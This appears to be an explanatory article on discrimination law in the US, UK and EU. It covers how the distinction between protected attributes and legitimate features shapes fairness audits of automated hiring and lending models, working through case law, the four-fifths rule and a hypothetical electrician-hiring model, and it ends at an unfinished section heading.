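# Protected attributes and legitimate features in discrimination law, and how the distinction shapes fairness audits of automated decisions

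## Protected attributes, neutral features and automated decisions

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and certain other decision-makers to treat people worse because of protected attributes, which are grounds named in statute, such as race, sex, age and disability. Decision-makers are largely free to use other facts about a person, and some of these, such as skill at the job or the means to repay a loan, are legitimate reasons for a decision. Lawmakers developed this distinction with human decision-makers in mind, but banks, employers and public agencies now leave many decisions wholly or partly to statistical models. The facts used in these models often carry information about race or sex even when neither is an input. A fairness audit checks whether a system disadvantages a protected group, and its result depends heavily on which of those facts the auditor treats as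 legitimate reasons for a decision.

### From features to a decision

An automated decision system takes features, which are pieces of information about a person, as input. Its developers choose a target, the outcome they want to predict, and fit a model to past cases where they know both the features and the outcome. In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the example of a bank that trains a system on data about earlier borrowers. The features are their occupation, income and age, and the target is whether they repaid. The bank then uses the system to approve or reject new applications.

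For each new applicant, the model produces a score, usually an estimated probability. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, write it as p̂(y | x), the estimated chance of outcome y given features x. The hat marks an estimate, since nobody observes the true probability. The simplest way to turn the score into a decision is to set a threshold, τ. The lender approves the loan if the estimated chance of default is at or below τ and refuses it otherwise. The right value of τ depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If a repaid loan earns £10 and a default costs £90, lending is profitable on average when the chance of default is below 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent the expected gain (0.9 × £10) equals the expected loss (0.1 × £90). A lender that earned more from each repaid loan, with the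 same loss on a default, could use the same model with a higher threshold.

A gap between groups can enter at any of these steps. In the ICO's example, the bank discovers during testing that its system tends to give women lower scores. This may be because few women borrowed in the past, so the model mostly fits men's repayment patterns, or because prejudiced refusals shaped the old records. Deleting the column for sex fixes neither problem, and other columns may carry the same information. The ICO warns that a redundancy model that uses working hours may discriminate by sex if more women than men in the sector work part-time. Working hours are a neutral feature, meaning one that does not mention a protected attribute. The word "neutral" describes only the feature's wording, not its effects or whether its use can be justified.

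### What the statutes list

US federal law has no single list of protected attributes, because Congress legislated sector by sector. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, trace the choice of sectors to history: work, education, housing, credit and public accommodation (such as hotels and restaurants) strongly affect the course of people's lives, and discrimination in each had served to subordinate some groups. The main employment statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Lending falls under the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* subchapter, and housing under the Fair Housing Act, whose central section is *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*. The UK has one statute for nearly all sectors, the *Equality Act 2010*.

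| Statute | Settings | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy), national origin |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Credit | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age; also income from public assistance and good-faith use of consumer-credit rights |
| Fair Housing Act (US) | Sale, rental, advertising and financing of housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, familial status, disability |
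| Equality Act 2010 (UK) | Work, services and public functions, premises, education, associations | Race, sex, religion or belief, age, disability, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, marriage and civil partnership |

Separate US statutes protect workers against discrimination by age and by disability.

EU law combines an open list of protected grounds with closed ones. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, in the Fundamental Rights Agency's edition, *Article 21*, bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, social origin, language, property, birth and a number of others. The directives that bind private employers and sellers have closed lists and a narrower scope. According to the reference page *Scope of EU non-discrimination law*, they protect sexual orientation, disability, religion and age only in employment, but also cover race and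 sex in goods and services. Courts do not readily add to the directives' lists. Training slides from the Academy of European Law (ERA) describe a case in which the EU's Court of Justice declined to add obesity to the employment directive.

Member states may go further. In France, *Comment savoir si je suis victime de discrimination ?* (2023), a guide by the equality body Défenseur des droits, lists more than 25 protected criteria, including surname, place of residence and vulnerability arising from one's economic situation. It also lists physical appearance and gives the example of an employer rejecting a job applicant for being obese.

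Protected attributes are legal categories, and a dataset column may match them poorly. "Race" in the *Equality Act 2010* includes nationality as well as colour and ethnic or national origins. A disability is an impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities, which few application forms record. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) note that machine-learning researchers often equate protected classes with marginalised groups, whereas US law protects race and sex symmetrically, so a white man can sue for discrimination just as a Black woman can. Some British protections are asymmetric. A person without a disability cannot claim discrimination merely because disabled people are treated better, and the characteristic of marriage and civil partnership does not cover single people.

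Many grounds that seem unfair are not legally protected. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a lender that rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The phone may reveal something about income, and many people would call the refusal unfair, but UK law does not protect spending habits, income or even poverty. This is the usual position, though there are exceptions, such as the French criterion of economic vulnerability and the American rule on public-assistance income. Protection also depends on the setting. Journalists showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity". Xiang and Raji note that the legal actions that followed reached only advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, and that Facebook restricted demographic targeting for those advertisements but not for others.

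Inside a covered setting, two basic prohibitions apply.

A decision-maker may not treat a person worse because of a protected attribute. American lawyers call such conduct disparate treatment. The nearest concept in UK and EU law is direct discrimination, which does not require intent.

A decision-maker also may not apply a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, unless the practice serves a real and lawful need. American lawyers call the wrong disparate impact and the defence business necessity. In the UK and EU, the wrong is called indirect discrimination, and the defence is that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

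### Protected and sensitive

Computer scientists often write "sensitive attribute" where a discrimination lawyer would write "protected attribute". This can cause confusion with data-protection law, which has its own list of sensitive information. In the UK, this is called special category data and covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. ICO's *What is special category data?* sets out how far the list overlaps with the characteristics protected by the Equality Act. Race, religion and sexual orientation are on both lists. Disability, pregnancy and gender reassignment may count as special category data where they reveal something about health. Sex, age and marriage are only on the Equality Act list, while trade union membership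 is only on the data-protection list. Financial data and criminal convictions are on neither, though separate data-protection rules govern convictions.

Data-protection law governs how organisations handle information, while discrimination law governs how their decisions affect people. The ICO cautions that complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other. Under data-protection law, an organisation must meet an extra legal condition before it processes special category data. A shop, for example, may keep its customers' names without meeting such a condition, but if it uses the names to guess ethnicity, it is processing special category data, however unsure the guess.

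Usage in computer science can be looser than in either body of law. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) treats socioeconomic status as the sensitive attribute in a scholarship example, although it is on neither British list.

### Three classes of feature

Dividing features into protected and unprotected is too coarse for an audit. Debt and hair length are both neutral features in a lending model. Debt bears on whether the applicant can repay. Hair length correlates with gender, and no plausible causal story connects it to default. An auditor who puts them in one class will either excuse too much or condemn too much, so a workable sorting needs three classes:

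- *Protected*: a statute names the attribute for the setting in question.
- *Legally grounded*: the law lets the decision rest on the feature, because the feature is tied to a lawful purpose.
- *Neutral but unjustified*: the feature mentions no protected attribute, and no lawful purpose supports its use.

Using a feature in the last class is not automatically unlawful. The lender that dislikes Android phones has no good reason for its rule, but the rule breaks discrimination law only if it disadvantages a protected group.

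Sargeant and Magnusson draw a similar classification from a Finnish case. A bank refused a man credit for online purchases based on a scoring system that used gender, first language, age and place of residence but did not use his income. Finland's non-discrimination tribunal ruled against the bank. On Sargeant and Magnusson's reading, it tested whether each input bore on the individual's likelihood of repaying and whether fundamental-rights law and the sector's rules permitted its use. Income, debts, assets and employment would have passed. Place of residence failed because there was no evidence that general data about an area showed whether a particular resident could repay. Gender failed because the law bars its use, although the system scored women higher and the man would have received credit had he been a woman. Using age was unjustified here, but the tribunal accepted that a lender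 might legitimately consider it for young people with little credit history. The classes can therefore overlap, since the law sometimes allows a decision to be based on a protected attribute.

Computer scientists reached their own version by way of causal diagrams. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes a definition by Salimi and colleagues that divides variables into admissible ones, through which a protected attribute may influence the outcome, and inadmissible ones, through which it may not. Write S for the protected attribute, O for the decision, and K for any set of the other features that includes all the admissible ones. The process is "justifiably fair" if, for every such K and every value k,

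P(O | do(S = s₀), do(K = k)) = P(O | do(S = s₁), do(K = k)),

where "do" means setting a variable by intervention instead of merely observing it. In words: hold the admissible features fixed, switch the person's sex, and the chances of each decision should stay the same. Suppose that women and men apply to different university departments, that departments differ in how many applicants they admit, and that sex affects admission in no other way. If department is admissible, the university passes. Reclassify department as inadmissible and the same university, with the same admissions, fails.

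The verdict therefore depends heavily on the classification, which does not come from the data. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* states that the classification expresses social norms and that users supply it. A statistician can measure how closely postcode correlates with race, but the measurement will not show whether postcode is an acceptable reason for a decision. The answer also depends on the decision being made. Sargeant and Magnusson consider postcode legitimate in pricing home insurance against floods, where it stands for terrain and past flooding, but illegitimate in university admissions, where it has no bearing on merit.

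Researchers who have to classify features as protected or legitimate often leave some unclassified. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), working with loan data, marks race and gender as protected and the type and duration of the loan as admissible, but labels age, postcode, income and education neither admissible nor inadmissible. A lawyer would have classified age, because the US credit statute names it, and income is one of the best-grounded features a lender can use. Some of these gaps therefore reflect a lack of legal input more than real doubt. Other features are hard for anyone to classify. Zheng and colleagues call this problem "attribute ambiguity" and give the example of a town that depends on one large factory. Once residents learn that the factory will close, the town's postcode predicts financial trouble that their present wealth does not yet show, but it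 also still correlates with race.

### A hiring tool with seven inputs

A hypothetical employer uses a model to rank applicants for electrician jobs. The model predicts good performance in the first year, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above a threshold. The model has seven features: whether the applicant holds the legally required licence, a skills test score, a rating from a past supervisor, postcode, criminal record, gaps in employment, and first name. The employer also records race and sex in a separate file, which the model never uses, so that an auditor can compare groups. UK data protection law treats these two attributes differently, because race is special category data and sex is not.

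Only the licence is easy to place. Nobody may lawfully do the job without it, so it is legally grounded.

The skills test looks nearly as safe. Title VII expressly allows employers to act on professionally developed ability tests that they do not design, intend or use to discriminate, and it forbids them to adjust the scores by race or sex. But Zheng and colleagues report that data scientists often consider standardised test scores inadmissible, because richer candidates can pay for better preparation and repeated attempts. Their example concerns scholarships, but a trade test with expensive preparatory courses would raise the same problem.

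A supervisor's rating is about work, which is a reason to treat it as a legitimate feature, but it is also one person's opinion. If the supervisor marked women down, the rating is what statisticians call a tainted variable, and an audit that compares only men and women with equal ratings will miss the discrimination in the ratings.

Postcode might matter to an employer whose electricians need to reach emergency calls quickly, though travel time would be a more direct measure. In France, place of residence is a protected criterion, so a postcode column that counts as a neutral feature in a country without that rule would be a protected attribute there.

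Neither Title VII nor the Equality Act lists criminal record as a protected attribute. Its relevance depends on the offence and the job, and it may matter more for an electrician who enters homes alone than for one on a building site. Whether someone has a record depends on policing as well as conduct, and the ICO names police stop-and-search of young Black men as an area with a history of discrimination.

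The class of an employment gap can change from one applicant to the next. Suppose three applicants each have a fourteen-month gap, so the model receives the same number for all of them. One took maternity leave, one was ill with a condition that amounts to a disability, and one went travelling. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, an employer who marks the first applicant down for having taken her leave discriminates against her. Marking the second down for a gap that arose from the disability is also discrimination, unless the employer can justify it or could not reasonably have known of the disability. The traveller has no comparable claim.

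An applicant's first name has no evident connection with the ability to wire a house. It is a neutral feature in the narrow sense that it does not state race or sex, but most readers would guess one or both from "Mohammed" or "Emily", and a model trained on enough past applicants can use the same association. Whether that makes the name a proxy (a stand-in for the protected attribute) or only an unjustified input depends on the definition of "proxy", which lawyers and computer scientists dispute.

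## Decisions made because of a protected attribute

An employer that rejects a woman because she is a woman commits disparate treatment in American law and direct discrimination in British law. In *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that liability for disparate treatment depends on whether the protected characteristic "actually motivated" the decision. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly asks whether, because of the characteristic, the decision-maker treated someone less favourably than they treat or would treat others. Because the Act includes the words "would treat", the claimant doesn't have to find a real person who was treated better, and a tribunal can instead imagine someone in the same circumstances who lacks the characteristic.

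The two definitions differ mainly in how they treat the decision-maker's state of mind. American courts describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, but the intent need not be hostile. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination even if the company meant to protect them, because its rule openly sorted workers by sex.

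Intent is irrelevant in Britain. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that a court asks only whether the protected characteristic was the reason for the treatment, and that a criterion corresponding exactly to the characteristic meets this test. A decision-maker can therefore discriminate directly without having thought about sex or race. US credit regulation, by contrast, has moved toward requiring intent. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) quotes a new official comment by the federal consumer-finance regulator, under which a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group.

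In UK law, direct discrimination also generally cannot be justified. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex cannot use the defence available for indirect discrimination, even if its aim is sensible.

### Proving the reason in an American court

Few employers put a discriminatory reason in writing, so American courts have a procedure for inferring one. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green was a Black mechanic and civil rights activist whom an aerospace manufacturer laid off in 1964. He protested that the company's hiring and firing were racist, and took part in a "stall-in", in which activists stopped their cars on the roads to the plant during the morning shift change. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing the protests. The Court set out three steps:

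1. The applicant makes an initial showing. He belongs to a racial minority, he applied and was qualified for an open job, the employer rejected him, and it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer puts forward "some legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason" for the rejection.
3. The applicant gets a fair chance to show that this reason is a pretext.

Green had made his initial showing, and the stall-in was a sufficient reason for the company to give at the next step. But the company could hold the stall-in against him only if it treated people of all races alike. The Court suggested that Green look for white employees who had done something equally serious to the company and were kept on or rehired.

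A plaintiff does not have to belong to a minority to make the initial showing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that a state agency had passed her over and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The appeals court required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group, and four other appeals courts had adopted or suggested similar rules. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. It also repeated that the burden of persuading the court stays with the plaintiff throughout. The employer only has to produce evidence of its reason for the decision, as the Court explained in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993).

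In Green's case the Court distinguished the refusal from the use of employment tests that exclude minority applicants, which an employer must show to be related to job performance. Its remark that the refusal had a "rational and neutral business justification" might still suggest that an employer's reason has to make business sense.

The U.S. Supreme Court made this separation explicit in *Raytheon*. Joel Hernandez had worked for a missile manufacturer for 25 years when he tested positive for cocaine and the company made him resign. More than two years later he reapplied, with a letter from an Alcoholics Anonymous counsellor about his recovery. The company refused him, and its witness cited a policy against rehiring anyone dismissed for misconduct. An appeals court held that this was not a legitimate reason, because the policy screened out recovered addicts and the company had not argued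 business necessity. The Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court had confused two kinds of claim. Business necessity matters in disparate-impact cases, but in a disparate-treatment case a neutral no-rehire policy is "by definition" a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason.

A reason for a decision can be unlawful without being discriminatory. In *Hazen Paper Co. et al. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man, apparently a few weeks before his pension would have vested. Firing someone to stop a pension from vesting violates a separate federal statute, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it is not in itself age discrimination. The Court reasoned that the pension depended on years of service, and a younger worker may have served longer than an older one.

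"Legitimate" is therefore a much weaker requirement here than in the phrase "legitimate feature". An employer that rejected every applicant with an Android phone would have a legitimate reason in the *McDonnell Douglas* sense, provided it applied the rule to everyone. A plaintiff could use the rule's arbitrariness only as evidence that the employer had invented it as an excuse. An auditor who approves every feature that would survive this procedure will approve every neutral but unjustified feature.

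The procedure has critics, including Justice Clarence Thomas, who has questioned whether judges should use it when deciding cases without a trial. In January 2026, the Court refused a petition to overrule it, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. The Court later declined another invitation to revisit it, as Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports.

### Accurate generalisations

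A statistical model generalises from past cases to new ones. If the law objected only to false generalisations, a well-validated model could use sex or race freely. Some judicial language suggests that the law is limited in this way. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights (2019), which advises on employment law in the US legislature, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that Congress protected workers aged 40 and over because of "inaccurate and stigmatizing stereotypes".

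The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view for sex in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department ran its own pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary received equal monthly pensions, but women live longer on average and so draw them for longer. The department therefore made women contribute 14.84 per cent more than men on the same salary, which left them with less take-home pay.

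Both sides accepted that women live longer than men on average. But the Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Those women would pay the surcharge throughout their careers and get nothing back for it. The Court compared them to a tall woman applying for a job that requires height. An employer may not reject her because women are shorter on average.

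The department argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidise women's pensions. The Court answered that in group insurance people at lower risk always subsidise people at higher risk, and that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. Actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race, and Congress had ruled out classifying people by race too. The department could not claim that it was charging for longevity rather than sex, because sex was the only factor in its calculation. Title VII has no defence based on cost. The Court's test was whether the department would have treated the person differently "but for" her sex.

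Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in part, argued that sex was a reasonable stand-in for all the unknown causes, biological and cultural, of women's longer lives. This is the department's best argument, since nobody can know in advance how long a given employee will live, but it would equally support using race in a pension table. The majority's answer covers much more than pensions. It wrote that individual risks and individual performance "may not be predicted by resort to classifications proscribed by Title VII".

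European insurers kept sex-based pricing for another three decades. A 2004 EU directive barred differences in individuals' premiums and benefits resulting from the use of sex as an actuarial factor in new contracts from the end of 2007, but let member states opt out where accurate data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. Two individuals and the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged Belgium's use of the opt-out (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*). The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) struck down the opt-out because it had no time limit, and sex-based pricing of new contracts had to end by 21 December 2012.

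*Test-Achats* rests on narrower reasoning than *Manhart*. EU legislators had chosen equal premiums for men and women, and the court held that they could not then allow a permanent exception. It did not hold that accurate statistics can never justify different prices, and the directive leaves insurers free to price by age.

Both rulings allow an insurer to use sex in estimating its total costs. *Manhart* expressly leaves insurers free to consider the make-up of a workforce when estimating a plan's probable cost. The rule quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) applies to differences between individuals' premiums. An insurer that expects 60 per cent of its customers to be women can use that figure to set a single price for everybody.

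### When a protected attribute may count

Title VII lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin where this is a "bona fide occupational qualification" reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The exception does not cover race or colour, so no such business need can justify hiring by race. The federal age statute has a similar exception, and courts read both narrowly. In *Johnson Controls*, a battery maker could not use the exception to exclude fertile women, because they could make batteries as well as anyone else.

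*Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985) is more instructive for people who build models. The airline made flight engineers retire at 60 and defended the rule on safety grounds. The Supreme Court held that an employer defending such a rule must have reason to believe that all or substantially all older workers would be unable to do the job safely, or show that testing them individually is highly impractical, so a higher average risk among people over 60 would not be enough.

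Credit law allows more use of statistics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists age as a protected attribute but lets a lender use it in a scoring system that is empirically derived and "demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender may not count old age against an applicant. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points to applicants under 30 and 25 points to those aged 30 to 61. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least 25 points, even if the lender's data would support fewer. The exception for age is in the Act itself, so the regulator could not have repealed it when it amended the regulation in 2026. Greenberg Traurig list the subjects of the core amendments, which took effect on 21 July, as disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

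In the UK, age is the main exception to the rule that direct discrimination cannot be justified. An employer may treat people differently by age if this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), a case about a law firm that made a partner retire at 65, the Supreme Court held that the aim must serve the public interest. Sharing jobs between generations can qualify, but merely cutting the employer's costs cannot.

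The Equality Act gives lenders and insurers more freedom. Financial firms may treat customers differently by age, but a firm that uses age to assess risk must rely on relevant information from a source it can reasonably trust. Insurers have a similar exception for disability, but the treatment must also be reasonable. With good evidence, a British lender could therefore give a 70-year-old fewer points than a 50-year-old, which an American lender could not do.

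British employers may also require a protected characteristic where the nature of the work calls for it and the requirement is proportionate. For example, a theatre may want a Black actor to play Othello. This exception covers race, unlike its American counterpart.

### Whether a protected input is enough

On one view, a model that takes sex as an input commits disparate treatment by doing so, if none of these exceptions applies. Computer scientists have often assumed this and advised developers to remove the attribute from the data. Xiang and Raji call equating the two "highly contestable", because disparate treatment depends on intent and a model has none. On the rival view, a claimant must show that someone fared worse because of the attribute.

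Much of this disagreement disappears once an auditor can run the model. Let f(x, s) be the decision for a person with other features x and sex s. The auditor keeps x fixed, changes s and compares

f(x, woman) with f(x, man).

If the two decisions match for every x, the column has no effect on decisions and disadvantages nobody. If they differ for some x, a person with those features gets a worse decision because of their sex, much as the women did in *Manhart*. This happened to the man in the Finnish credit case, since the bank would have lent to an otherwise identical woman.

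No one can run this experiment on a human manager, so courts need the *McDonnell Douglas* steps. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove because they can be tested this way, if the law requires developers to keep their data and models for inspection. They also warn that people can still discriminate through their choice of target, inputs and training sample.

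*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes such "attribute-flipping" as the usual reasoning in disparate-treatment cases but criticises it as brittle. If an auditor flips the sex of an applicant who has taken maternity leave, the model has to assess a man who has taken maternity leave, and it has had no past cases of that kind to learn from.

A harder problem arises when the other features are biased. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that uses teachers' recommendation letters to predict how applicants will perform. Suppose, for illustration, that teachers rate Black pupils one point too low on a ten-point scale. A Black and a white applicant both have letters worth 7, but an unbiased teacher would have given the Black applicant 8. A model without race as an input must give them the same prediction. A model with race as an input may learn that Black students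 do better than their letters suggest, and predict 8 for the Black applicant and 7 for the white applicant. If the cut-off is 7.5, the college then admits only the Black applicant.

The college has treated the white applicant worse because of race if the comparison is with a Black applicant whose letter has the same rating, but not if it is with a Black applicant of the same ability. On the second comparison, the race-blind model disadvantages Black applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues consider the legal answer unclear. *Manhart* supports the first comparison, because the decision would have been different but for the applicant's race, and better prediction was no defence in that case. After *Ames*, an employer that used such a model could expect a court to hear a white applicant's claim on the same terms as anyone else's.

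Under British law, using a protected characteristic appears to be unlawful only if someone is treated less favourably as a result. Sargeant and Magnusson find no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic, and suggest that a model may lawfully use one if this improves accuracy without treating anyone less favourably. They also note that the UK has no legal guidance on the point. Avoiding less favourable treatment is hard where places are limited, since an input that moves one applicant above the threshold will usually push another below it.

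The electrician employer's model has no column for race or sex, so an auditor can't change those values to see whether its decisions change. The model would pass this test even if it rejected nearly every woman who applied.

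## Neutral features with unequal effects

An employer whose hiring model has no column for sex can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, whatever it intended.

The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). At its generating plant in North Carolina, Duke Power had long confined Black workers to the labour department, where every job paid less than any job elsewhere in the plant. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require two aptitude tests, in addition to a high-school diploma, for new staff in the other departments. Neither requirement measured the ability to learn a particular job, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule did good work without a diploma. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men.

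In Griggs v. Duke Power Co., the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the company's job requirements, which included a high school diploma. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and called business necessity the "touchstone". It added that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications. A diploma could be a legitimate feature for a job that draws on what schools teach, but no evidence connected it to the work at Duke Power.

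### The three steps

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k). A case has up to three steps:

1. The claimant shows that the employer uses a "particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If it fails, it loses.
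3. If it succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative practice that would have served its needs with less disparity.

At the second step the employer must persuade the court, whereas under *McDonnell Douglas* it only has to produce evidence of its reason. The federal age statute also allows disparate-impact claims but gives employers the easier defence of having relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

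The test in British and EU law is whether a "provision, criterion or practice" puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, or would do so. The word "would" allows people to challenge a rule in new software before anyone has statistics on its effects. The test has no numerical threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice looked for a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men who could meet a condition, and doubted that 68.9 per cent of women against 77.4 per cent of men was a large enough gap. The court was less demanding in *CHEZ* (2015), a case about an electricity company that mounted meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, and held that a disadvantage need not be especially serious or obvious to count.

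A British claimant doesn't have to explain why the disadvantage arises. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), minority ethnic civil servants passed a test required for promotion at about 40 per cent of the white pass rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they could bring their claim, although the employer could still show that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. The ruling matters for opaque models because their users often can't explain a gap either. British and EU courts have no separate third step and instead consider alternatives when they decide whether the practice is proportionate.

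### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't specify how large a disparity must be. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted the best-known threshold in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparity (EEOC, 2024).

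Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 36 of 80 women. The selection rates are 60 and 45 per cent, so the ratio is

0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75,

which is below 0.8. With three more women selected, the ratio would have been 0.81.

Because a ratio takes no account of sample size, courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. One common test divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error:

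z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, here 96 out of 180. The result is about 2.0. The Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" as hard to attribute to chance, so this employer is on the borderline. If it had selected 15 of 25 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only 1.0. A large employer that selected 60 per cent of 10,000 men and 54 per cent of 8,000 women would have a ratio of 0.9 and a z of about 8.

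Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A gap that fails the rule may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, or if special recruitment has made the applicant pool unusual.

The ratio is also insensitive to differences in refusal rates when most people succeed. If a lender approves 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, even though the lender refuses women five times as often as men.

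The four-fifths rule is a screening rule that helps agencies decide where to look. An employer whose ratio is below four-fifths may still be able to justify its practice, and an employer can lose in court even if its ratio is higher. The guidelines that set out the rule don't apply to age or disability, so an auditor who reports a four-fifths ratio for older applicants is applying a convention from another part of the law.

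### What counts as the practice

A claimant has to identify a particular practice to challenge. Someone suing the electrician employer could challenge its use of employment gaps, the score that the model computes from all seven features, the threshold for an interview, or the whole tool. The choice affects what the employer has to justify. If the claimant proves that employment gaps cause the disparity, the employer must justify using them. A disparity is easier to prove for the whole tool, but the employer may then answer that the tool as a whole predicts performance, which can be true even if one of the seven features is unjustified.

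The threshold is the easiest part to isolate, because an auditor can apply a different threshold to the same scores. Suppose that men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the women's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. Three thresholds then give these results:

| Threshold | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| Middle | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
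| High | 16% | 10% | 0.61 |

The same model passes the four-fifths rule at the low threshold and fails it at the other two. An employer therefore learns little from a vendor's audit unless the vendor tested the threshold the employer will use. The EEOC also warns that evidence good enough to justify using a test as pass/fail may not justify ranking candidates by the same test.

Individual features are harder to separate. In a model that simply adds up points, the gap between men's and women's average scores splits exactly into one part per feature:

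gap = b₁(m₁ − w₁) + b₂(m₂ − w₂) + … + b₇(m₇ − w₇),

where b is the number of points per unit of a feature, and m and w are the men's and women's averages for it. More complex models don't split this way. Imagine one that rejects only applicants who have both a long employment gap and a distant postcode, a description that fits 10 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If the auditor sets everyone's employment gap to zero, the model rejects nobody and the disparity vanishes. Giving everyone a nearby postcode has the same effect, so each feature seems to cause the entire disparity. Now imagine that either condition is enough for rejection and that the same people meet both. Changing one feature then makes no difference, because the other still excludes them, and neither feature seems to cause anything.

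Under an exception in Title VII, a court may treat a decision-making process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A memorandum by the exception's sponsors gives the example of minimum height and weight rules that an employer uses together to measure strength.

Rerunning a model with one input changed does not always show which feature is responsible, as the two imaginary models illustrate. This weakens an argument an employer could make, that software is always separable because anyone with access can rerun it this way. A claimant also can't run this test until the employer or vendor hands over the model, and it would be odd to require the claimant to isolate a feature before getting the only evidence that could isolate it.

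When a hiring process has several stages, a balanced final result does not excuse an unequal result at an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that the overall promotion rate was 23 per cent for Black candidates and 14 per cent for white candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed the test to challenge it. Under the more lenient guidelines, federal agencies usually take no action over a single component if the whole process shows no adverse impact. An audit that checks only final hires may therefore satisfy a federal agency but miss a valid private claim.

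A decision process can still be subject to disparate-impact analysis even if it includes a human reviewer. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this analysis can apply to promotions that supervisors decide at their discretion.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

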